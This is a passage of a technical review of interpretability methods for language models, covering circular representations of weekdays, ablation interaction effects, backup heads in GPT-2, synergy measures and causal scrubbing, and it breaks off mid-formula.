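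They ran 294 such patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how far the logits shifted from the original answer to the new one. In early layers, patching only the circle worked almost as well as patching the whole activation at that layer. It usually worked better than patching all five principal components, but the comparison was uneven because the circular patch averaged out the rest of the activation. The five-component patch left the rest unchanged, so other traces of the original day could interfere with the new one. Interventions stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a similar early phase in three models by shifting whole activations.

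Changing a network's output by patching a subspace doesn't always show that the network normally uses that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a patch can combine two directions that the network doesn't use. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies. Patching either direction alone doesn't change the output, but patching along the diagonal between them does, because it pushes the dormant direction to an unusual value. The two unused directions then look like one indivisible unit. The circular probe is less exposed to this problem because the top principal components are by construction the directions that vary most.

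Engels and colleagues also moved the activation off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral 7B. They tried 100 angles at radii from 0 to 2 and recorded which day got the highest logit. They conclude that the model encodes the day in the angle. The linear readout above would produce the same pattern, because doubling the radius doubles every logit and leaves their order unchanged. Recording only the top day therefore cannot show whether the two coordinates contribute separately, but recording all the logits at the same points could.

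The last experiment checked whether this was the same circle that the search through SAE latents had found. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe within the plane from the SAE cluster. A more negative average logit difference means a stronger shift to the new day, and this probe gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. When they applied the two layer-8 probes to layer 6, the SAE probe gave −2.32 and the ordinary one gave 0.029. The model therefore uses the plane that the search found without labels, and that plane carries over to layer 6 better than the plane fitted to the task.

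### What happens after the circle

The circle for the starting day suggested that the models might add by rotating it. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in late layers of Mistral 7B and took it as a hint of such an algorithm. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B handles similar tasks with ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When they patched the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model tended to answer February. When they patched from month questions into ordinary sums, the model output the month question's sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. A circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs in layer 18.

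The addition itself does use circles, but their periods fit base 10: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the neurons use one input in the first sum and the other in the second, so they form the kind of products needed to add angles. Because the nonlinear function acts on a weighted sum of coordinates, a single neuron's output need not split into a separate part for each coordinate, even when the coordinates belong to the same circle.

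The neurons also fall into groups, one for each period, and the groups write along perpendicular directions. Two neurons handle period 2, the parity of the sum. Removing them shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This suggests that the network handles different periods separately but computes jointly within each one. But when Feucht and colleagues steered the model, they set the sine and cosine for each period together, so they did not test whether a single circle splits.

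Other work suggests that the weekday circle may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with times of day in Llama-3.1-8B and again saw small shifts towards neighbouring days. But phrases that don't give a time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while a movement of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Continuous quantities may behave differently, since Bhalla and colleagues found that outputs changed smoothly along the curves for colour and temperature.

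Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday plane may split into an angle that represents the day and a radius that represents certainty, a split that a rotation can't make. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre as the odds became more even, but stayed close to the direction of one of the days. At even odds, the radius was 21–27% smaller than when the day was certain. This experiment only measured the radius, so it doesn't show whether later layers use it.

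### Helices, counts and grids

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the numbers 0 to 99 as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They tested it in GPT-J by replacing the activation for one number in a sum with the helix's fitted activation for another. At the best layer, patching in the real activation raised the logit of the new answer by 8.34. The full helix raised it by 7.21 and the circles alone by 6.83, so removing the line weakened the effect only slightly. They also compared different sets of circles, but never separated a sine from its cosine. The helix misses part of the representation. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, while the same number of principal components raised it by 6.65.

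*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a twisting curve in six dimensions. Removing all six dimensions did substantial damage only when the next token was a line break, and patching them together changed where the model broke the line. The study did not break this subspace into single coordinates, but the circuit it describes uses both multiplication and addition. Attention heads compare the character count with the line width through an inner product, which multiplies coordinates of one by coordinates of the other. The model then decides whether the next word fits by using the number of characters remaining and the length of the word. These are stored in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum is enough for this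 step. Although the character count is active almost everywhere in such text, whether the computation divides into separate parts depends on the step.

Other tests also remove or keep several directions together. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) removes the top three components of a similar counting curve in Llama-3.1-8B. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) keeps or removes five periodic components in models trained on modular arithmetic. Keeping them preserves the solution and removing them destroys it. This shows that the set matters, but not whether its members work jointly.

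Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested separate coordinates in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words, and the model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted horizontal position and left the vertical position nearly the same, and steering along the other did the reverse. The sheet was therefore successfully split into two coordinates, but these follow its curve. Steering in a straight line between two positions made the predictions jump, so a test limited to straight directions could have missed the split.

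A similar test on a circle would patch the cosine and sine separately and compare the sum of their effects with the effect of patching both. If the patches are small enough, any computation that responds smoothly will look divisible. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole, to first order in the size of the changes. This holds even if the network multiplies the parts. If a and b change by small amounts s and t, their product changes by at + bs + st, and only st, the smallest term, depends on both changes.

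## Do the effects of removing parts add up?

Larger changes leave more room for a term that depends on both parts, and the largest change is to remove a part altogether. Let Y measure how well a network does on a task, for instance by the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Removing part A lowers Y by d(A), removing part B lowers it by d(B), and removing both lowers it by d(A, B). The interaction effect is

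I(A, B) = d(A, B) − d(A) − d(B).

The difference d(A, B) − d(A) − d(B) is zero whenever Y is the sum of a term that depends only on A and a term that depends only on B. It also equals the amount by which removing B changes the effect of removing A, since d(A, B) − d(B) is the effect of removing A from a network that already lacks B.

For three parts, one subtracts the single effects and the pairwise interactions from the joint effect:

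I(A, B, C) = d(A, B, C) − d(A) − d(B) − d(C) − I(A, B) − I(A, C) − I(B, C).

The effect of removing a larger group is likewise the sum of its members' individual effects and the interactions of all its subgroups of two or more.

### A copied bit and a parity

Suppose two parts of a network carry the same random bit, 1 or −1, and the right answer is that bit. Later layers add the two copies and output the sign of the sum. If we set one copy to zero, the sum still has the right sign, so accuracy stays at 100%. If we set both to zero, the output no longer depends on the bit, and accuracy falls to 50%. The single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 50 points, so the interaction is +50 points.

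Now suppose the two parts carry different random bits and the right answer is their product. Zeroing either bit makes the product zero, so the network guesses and loses 50 points. It also loses 50 points when both bits are zeroed, so the interaction is 50 − 100 = −50.

The copied bit is an example of redundancy and the parity an example of synergy, and only the parity is irreducible. One can permanently delete either copy without loss, so a large positive interaction is a sign that two parts can replace each other, which is nearly the opposite of both being necessary. The signs reverse if one starts from a network with both parts missing and measures what each adds. Restoring both copies then adds less than the sum of what each adds alone, while restoring both parity bits adds more.

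A negative interaction can also arise without a joint computation. Suppose A passes a bit to B, and B passes it to the output. This chain never combines two variables, but removing A, B or both lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the interaction is −50, as it is for parity. Removing A while holding B at the value it would normally have distinguishes the two cases. The chain then gives the right answer, while the parity circuit's accuracy stays at chance.

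### The choice of scale

Whether effects add up also depends on how we measure performance. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.4 without A, to 0.4 without B, and to 0.2 without both. The single effects are 0.4 each and the joint effect is 0.6, so the interaction is −0.2. But each removal halves the probability whether or not the other part is present, so the effects on the log probability add exactly. Each single removal lowers the log odds by 1.79 and removing both lowers them by 2.77, so on that scale the interaction is −0.81. When only two answers are possible, the log odds equal the difference between their logits.

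If removing either part alone does some damage, and removing the other as well always does more, then some increasing change of scale makes the two effects add. The idealised cases above are exceptions when we measure accuracy. Removing one copy does no damage, removing the second parity bit does no further damage, and no increasing change of scale can alter either fact.

The effects of removing the two copies of the bit can still add up in the logits. If each copy contributes 2 to the margin between the right and wrong logits, removing them one at a time lowers the margin from 4 to 2 to 0. The redundancy appears only when the network picks the larger logit, because a margin of 2 still gives the right answer. Logits are often the most sensible scale because the step from the residual stream to the logits is linear, apart from a normalisation. The effects of removing parts that write to the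 output separately should therefore roughly add.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how parts interact when it is close to 100% or 0%. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 Small on copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where it scored 99.5%, and on addition, where it scored 0.0%. When accuracy is near 100%, removing either of two unrelated parts can reduce the model's confidence without changing its answer, while removing both changes the answer. The two parts would then look like copies of each other. When accuracy is 0%, no removal can lower it, so every interaction measured this way is zero. The log-probability of the right answer still varied in both tasks.

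Huang also found a more basic error in existing code for removing attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer with one linear map. The code zeroed a slice of the mixed output, so it removed a little of every head. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of removing heads properly, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Interactions computed with the faulty code would be between slices of the mixed output rather than between heads.

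### The interaction inside a single patch

Researchers often patch components one at a time and never test them together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the effect of a single patch can include an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it.

Much of their evidence comes from a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A corrupted version of the prompt has three different names, so nothing in it indicates which name should come next.

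Write F(m, r) for the model's performance when a component outputs m and the rest of the network contributes r at the same point in the residual stream. The clean prompt gives m and r, and the corrupted prompt gives m′ and r′. There are two ways to patch the component:

- noising runs the clean prompt and inserts the corrupted output, with effect F(m, r) − F(m′, r);
- denoising runs the corrupted prompt and inserts the clean output, with effect F(m, r′) − F(m′, r′).

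The noising effect minus the denoising effect is

F(m, r) − F(m′, r) − F(m, r′) + F(m′, r′).

This is the interaction between the component and its bypass. It has the opposite sign to I because it measures the gain from adding clean values, while I measures the loss from removing them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the denoising effect as the component's own effect, and the noising effect as that effect plus the interaction. This is a convention, since denoising also measures the component in only one context, the corrupted one.

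Denoising and noising can give very different results. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which copies the right name to the output, denoising gives 2.58 and noising gives 0.29. Noising has a small effect because the rest of the network largely makes up for the missing head on the clean prompt. For an induction head in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name, denoising gives 0.02 and noising gives 1.08. Restoring this head in the corrupted prompt has almost no effect because the heads it works with have no repeated name to process.

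The size of the gap depends on how curved the later layers are. The component and its bypass both add to the residual stream, so performance depends only on their sum, and F(m, r) = Ψ(m + r) for some function Ψ. Let s = m − m′ and t = r − r′ be the two changes between the prompts. Moving the component by s changes Ψ by an amount that depends on the slope of Ψ in that direction. The gap measures how much this amount changes when the bypass also moves by t, and a change in slope is a second derivative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this exact:

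gap = sᵀ H t, and |gap| ≤ ‖s‖ · ‖t‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖,

where ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives and H is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. If the later layers compute a simple product of the two contributions, the gap is just st, the same term that small patches miss.

A small gap therefore has several possible causes. The later layers may be linear over the relevant range, or they may handle the two contributions separately, as they mostly do in networks compiled from known programs. The two prompts may also be so similar that s and t are small, in which case the result is weak evidence about the computation.

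The experiments fit this account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by noising and by denoising, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. With three names in GPT-2 Medium, it was 0.15. The same head can seem important or irrelevant depending on the direction of the patch.

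In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 with pairs of prompts that differed in one pronoun. The effect of patching all attention heads together differed from the sum of their separate effects by only 0.7% to 11.3%. They concluded that the heads work mostly independently, but the effects could have nearly added even if the heads worked jointly, because changing "she" to "he" moves the activations very little.

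Averaging over prompts can hide interactions too. For a product of two numbers, the gap is st, the product of the two changes, which is positive on some prompts and negative on others. If the changes are unrelated and average to zero, the mean gap is zero even though the computation is entirely an interaction. In GPT-2, the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than its average size for 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit for the indirect-object task. Researchers should report the typical size of the interaction on single prompts as well as its mean.

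### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example of non-additive effects comes from the same circuit. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Researchers found eight others, called backup name movers, by removing the first three and looking for heads that took over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroed these heads separately and together. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong name by 2.57. The table shows how much this margin falls.

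| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects nearly add within each group, but not between the groups. If we treat each group as one part, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The effects of removing random sets of eleven heads were roughly additive, so the excess isn't a general result of removing many heads.

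Gong and colleagues also traced how the network compensates. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin directly and the backups contribute 0.57. When the name movers are removed, the backups' contribution rises to 1.68. The other 133 heads go from −0.77 to +0.39, so they make up for about as much of the loss as the backups do. To check that the backups' response mattered, the researchers removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond.

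We would expect this positive interaction from copies, and it gives no reason to call the eleven heads one indivisible unit. The model can do most of the task with either group alone, so it is reasonable to divide the heads into name movers and backups. A researcher who looked only for departures from additivity would have ranked this pair of groups among the most irreducible parts of the circuit.

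The result also depends on how one removes the heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on the three-name prompt instead of with zero. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers then had interactions of 0.02 or less in size with the name movers. The largest interaction, 0.60, involved a backup that normally hurts performance on the task. Removing it from the intact model raised the margin by 0.36, but removing it after the name movers had been removed lowered the margin by 0.24.

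The choice of replacement matters less in a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Replacing the outputs of two early feed-forward layers with their means reduced performance by 1.11, compared with 0.37 and 0.52 when the researchers replaced each layer's output separately. The interaction was therefore +0.22. It was +0.19 when they used outputs from another prompt instead of means.

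The sign of an interaction is also harder to interpret in a real network than in the small cases. Four heads in the indirect-object circuit steer the name movers away from the repeated name, using information from nine earlier heads. All 36 pairs of an earlier head and a steering head had negative interactions, down to −0.50, which is consistent with a chain. The steering heads also influence two heads that push the model towards the wrong name, and all eight of these pairs had positive interactions, although they are chains too. Removing one steering head halved the harm done by one of these two heads, from 1.25 to 0.62. Removing an upstream part shrinks the effect of the downstream part towards zero, which makes the interaction negative if the downstream part was helping and positive if it was doing harm. A positive sign therefore suggests redundancy only when both parts help.

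The effect of removing a whole group of heads can change sign in the same way. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the margin by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because they then push towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, though nobody has shown that they compute anything jointly.

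### Three-bit parity and the number of subsets

Pairwise tests have a further weakness when a computation needs more than two inputs. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove this for the parity of three random bits, with the bits and their parity written as 0 or 1. They replace missing bits with random bits and measure the squared error. With all three bits, the error is 0. With fewer, the output is right half the time, so the average error is 1/2.

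The average output of three-bit parity stays at 1/2 until all three bits are known, then jumps to 0 or 1. Some standard scores from game theory, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, measure a pair's interaction starting from no known bits, so they give every pair a score of zero. Other scores average the interaction over whether the third bit is known. The interaction is 0 without the third bit and either +1/2 or −1/2 with it, so the average is +1/4 or −1/4. The sign depends only on whether the parity is 1 or 0. Someone who read positive scores as synergy and negative ones as redundancy would therefore give the same three bits opposite labels on different inputs.

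The theorem covers this example, and Aghilar and colleagues say the theorem does not rule out pairwise scores in general. The problem comes partly from the choice of baseline. Removing one bit from the intact network lowers performance by 1/2, and removing two lowers it by the same amount, so each pair has an interaction of −1/2. A pairwise test that starts from the intact network therefore detects the three-bit parity, though it can't distinguish it from a two-bit parity.

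Their alternative gives each part three numbers instead of one per pair. All three are calculated from the part's gains, which are how much it reduces the error when added to each possible set of other parts. The unique contribution is the smallest gain. The redundant contribution is the gain with no other parts present minus the smallest gain. The synergistic contribution is the largest gain minus the gain with no other parts present. Here are the values for the small cases, with the error rate as the measure. The interaction is for one pair of parts, measured from the intact network.

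| Circuit | Interaction | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a bit | +1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Parity of two bits | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Parity of three bits | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chain of two parts | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The three numbers distinguish copies from parities, and they can show that one part is redundant in some contexts and synergistic in others. But they don't distinguish chains from parities. When Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of the indirect-object circuit, they found the strongest synergy across roles between the induction head and the steering heads. These pairs are among those that Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain as a chain.

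Other results are also hard to interpret. Aghilar and colleagues describe heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their pairs of name movers averaged 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy. One name mover had a redundant contribution of 1.37, although adding it with no other heads present gained only 0.15. If another head duplicated it, its gain could fall from 0.15 to zero, which would account for 0.15 of the 1.37. The remaining 1.21 arises because the head does harm in its worst context. The measure uses the smallest and largest gains over all contexts, so it depends on extreme cases, some of which may be combinations that never occur in the network.

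The method also requires the error for every subset of parts. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable. The 26 heads of the full circuit have about 67 million, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Sampling the subsets instead may miss the worst context, which can make the estimate of the unique contribution too high.

Testing one proposed split takes far fewer runs. Checking whether groups A and B contribute separately takes only four: the intact network, the network without A, without B, and without both. The gap between the effect of removing both groups and the sum of their separate effects is the total of all interactions, of every size, that link them. Gong and colleagues use the same idea to find backups, measuring how much each candidate head's effect grows after they remove the name movers. This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared ones. A random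 known backup ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the strongest of the standard attribution scores they computed on the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers, which also needs only the intact model, reached 93%, but removing the heads it picked reproduced the effect of losing the known backups less closely. When the researchers instead measured growth after removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to about 40%, so the growth depends on which heads are missing.

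A sum can miss interactions between the groups, however, because positive and negative ones may cancel. Ruling out every split also still takes a lot of work, because ten parts can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and the number roughly doubles with each part added.

### The synergistic core

A different approach is to measure synergy without removing anything. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, do this with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y. Some of it is available from either source (R), some from only one of them (U₁ and U₂), and some only from both together (S). The mutual informations must satisfy

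I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,
I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁,
I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂.

If both sources are copies of the target bit, then R = 1 and the rest are zero. If the target is the parity of two random bits, then S = 1 and the rest are zero. In general there are three equations for four unknowns, so we have to define one of them separately, usually R.

The researchers had several language models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, write 100-token responses to prompts ranging from grammar correction to abstract reasoning. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. For every pair of heads, they measured how much information the two current lengths carry about the next two, using an extension of the decomposition to time series. They kept the information that was synergistic at both times and the information that was redundant at both times. They then averaged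 these values over each head's partners and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while those in early and late layers were more redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are subnetworks that the model switches between, showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

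Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then found that removing heads in order, starting with the most synergistic, changed the models' output distributions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced it least. They also trained half of the heads in a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. Training the synergistic half worked better than training a random or redundant half when they used reinforcement learning, but the choice made no significant difference with supervised training.

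These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but they don't test whether the heads work jointly. That would require comparing the damage from removing the heads all at once to the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The random heads also came from the whole network, while the synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle, so part of the difference may reflect depth. Huang controlled for depth in GPT-2 Small by drawing comparison heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

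The measure of synergy itself can also mislead. Solving the equations above for S gives

S = I(Y; X₁, X₂) − I(Y; X₁) − I(Y; X₂) + R,

so any overestimate of R becomes an equal overestimate of S. According to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, the core study sets R to the smaller of the two single-source informations. They note that this rule suits normally distributed variables but in other settings may give only an upper bound on the redundancy.

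Suppose the two sources are unrelated random bits and the target is the pair of them. Each source carries one bit about the target, and together they carry two. The rule gives R = 1 and therefore S = 1, although nothing combines the two bits. The core study has a similar target, the next state of both heads. Two heads that don't affect each other could therefore score as synergistic if their activity changes slowly from token to token. This matters especially for variables that are always active, because a slowly changing count predicts its own next value.

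The study also covers only pairs. Riedl and Rosas point out that its claims concern the density of pairwise synergy, and no pair of bits carries any information about a three-bit parity. The full decomposition becomes intractable at around six sources. The study also reduces each head to the length of its output, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This discards the vector's direction, which may hold most of what the head writes.

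Even a perfect measure of synergy would depend on the parts one starts with. Riedl and Rosas stress that the theory does not determine whether a part is a neuron, a head or a layer. In the earlier example of the parity of two random bits a and b, the synergy is one bit if the parts are a and b. If the parts are instead the product ab and b, they are still two independent random bits that determine both a and b, but the synergy is zero because the first part is already the parity. Something earlier in the network then has to compute the product. High synergy between two heads is therefore evidence that dividing the network into heads does not split the computation, but a different division might still split it.

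## How much performance survives when everything outside an explanation is scrambled?

A researcher who has a different division in mind can test it by changing everything that should not matter under that division and checking whether the network still performs well. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned this idea into a general procedure meant to give a whole explanation a single score. Earlier studies had mostly used a separate check for each claim, which left readers to judge how much the checks proved together.

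### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three components:

- a graph of the network, whose nodes are steps of the computation and whose arrows show which results feed into which steps;
- a smaller graph, the explanation, whose nodes compute simple features of the input;
- a mapping that gives each node of the explanation its own node in the network, with matching arrows.

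Researchers may redraw the network's graph first, for instance by writing an activation as a sum of terms or merging several heads into one node, as long as the redrawn graph gives the same outputs. Any network node outside the mapping is unimportant under the hypothesis. The mapping implies only that if two inputs give a node of the explanation the same value, the matching activations in the network are interchangeable. It doesn't specify how a feature is encoded in an activation.

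Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, illustrate this with a network that receives three numbers. It should output "true" if x₁ or x₂ is above 3. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and node D combines their results. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether x₁ is above 3, B represents whether x₂ is above 3, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C doesn't matter. A run of the test works backwards from the output:

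1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer, "true", for scoring.
2. For D, draw an input on which the explanation gives D the same value, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether x₁ is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, draw one that agrees with it on whether x₂ is above 3, such as (7, 2, 5). For C, draw any input.
4. A should need only x₁, so give it x₁ = 4 and take x₂ and x₃ from a random input. Likewise, give B x₂ = 2 and take the other two numbers from another random input.
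5. Compute A, B and C, pass the results to D, and score D's output against the reference answer.

The reference input had x₂ = 6, but B now computes with x₂ = 2. The hypothesis permits this swap because D should depend only on whether at least one number is above 3. If D also depended on how many numbers are above 3, the swap would change its output and could lower the score. Averaging the score over many runs gives the scrubbed performance.

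When a node has several unimportant inputs, the procedure takes all their values from the same random example. Otherwise the result would depend on arbitrary choices in drawing the graph, such as whether an attention layer appears as one node or as one node per head.

A related test, the interchange intervention, replaces a value with one that has a different meaning and checks whether the output changes as predicted. It is part of the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a foundation for interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as the two popular ways to check whether a circuit is causally responsible for a behaviour.

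### The loss-recovered score

Redwood's researchers convert the scrubbed loss to a percentage:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network).

L_network is the intact network's loss, and L_shuffled is its loss when each output is scored against the label of a random input. The result is negative if the scrubbed network's loss is higher than L_shuffled and above 100% if it is lower than L_network, so it can't be read as a fraction of the behaviour explained.

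The zero point is also very low for a confident network, because confident wrong answers add a lot of loss. Redwood's first test case was a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Its loss was 0.0003 with the true labels and 4.30 with shuffled ones. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87% on the loss-recovered scale.

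### A network that checks parentheses

A sequence of parentheses is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing ones and never closes one that isn't open. The transformer has three layers with two heads each. According to Redwood Research, two heads check that the counts are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis, and a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. The researchers then added that the count check uses the proportion of opening parentheses, which a head in the first layer computes and writes along one direction at the first position, and that the depth-checking head checks every position for a violation.

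| Claims in the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads | 93% |
| Roles, and source of the count check | 88% |
| Roles, and source of the depth check | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

More specific claims permit more swaps, so errors in the explanation have more chances to lower performance. The full hypothesis can combine up to 51 different inputs in one run. Errors can also compound. Adding the count claims to the roles alone lowers performance by 5 points and adding the depth claims lowers it by 9, but adding both lowers it by 21.

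The 84% and 72% scores are hard to interpret because both are below the 87% that the program with a constant guess would get. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this for the 72% result but still considered the explanation meaningful. Scrubbing leaves the network just as confident when it is wrong, and they expected that rescaling its confidence would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess.

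The score can also change little when a supposedly essential part loses its information. The first-layer head is supposed to supply the proportion for the count check, but scrambling that information too only lowered the score from 88% to 84%.

### Revising an account of induction

The other test case was induction, in which a token recurs and the model predicts the token that followed it before. If "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "ley" after a second "urs". *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests on a language model with two attention layers. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine where to copy a value from.

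In the simple account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it. The second-layer induction heads use these marks as keys and take their queries and values directly from the tokens. The researchers scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and then together, on text where induction tends to help.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
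| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Here, a score of 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213), not the loss with shuffled labels, and 100% is the intact model's loss (0.160). A score of 35% therefore corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, and 86% to about 0.167. These percentages are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

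The researchers preferred the 86% hypothesis to the 91% one because it explains more. The 91% hypothesis leaves four heads intact, so they could be doing anything, while the 86% hypothesis replaces the attention of three of them with a simple rule. These three heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, copies of a token differ only in position, which doesn't affect what the heads copy, so attending to an earlier copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. A further revision raised the score to 89% by treating some tokens separately, such as those that follow "a" or "an", because the head that marks previous tokens behaves differently on those tokens.

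### What a shortfall shows

The same model scored 35% under the simple account of induction and 86% under a different one. The first score showed that the simple account was wrong, but not that induction in this model resists explanation, since a low score only counts against the hypothesis being tested.

The remaining shortfall may also come from many small, largely unrelated mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

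A high score can also be uninformative. Suppose a hypothesis has only one node, which represents whether the sequence is balanced and maps to the whole parenthesis network. The only permitted swap replaces the network's output on one sequence with its output on another that has the same label. This leaves the average loss unchanged, so the hypothesis scores 100% without explaining anything.

Finding evidence of irreducibility requires comparing hypotheses. If a coarse hypothesis passes and every finer one researchers try fails, the coarse node may have no simpler parts of the kinds they proposed. In a network that computes the parity of two random bits, a hypothesis with a single node for their product passes. A hypothesis in which only one bit matters scores 0%, because scrambling the other bit makes the output independent of the right answer.

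But another fine-grained hypothesis passes the same test. In it, one node carries the first bit, another carries the second, and a third multiplies them. Each swap preserves the value of the bit being carried, so the product stays correct. The weekday circle similarly splits into a horizontal and a vertical coordinate without loss, since each swap preserves the coordinate's value. Scrubbing tests which information each part needs, but not how the last node combines the parts.

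One can test the combination by writing a node's output as a sum and scrambling one of the terms. Consider a neuron that outputs

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂,

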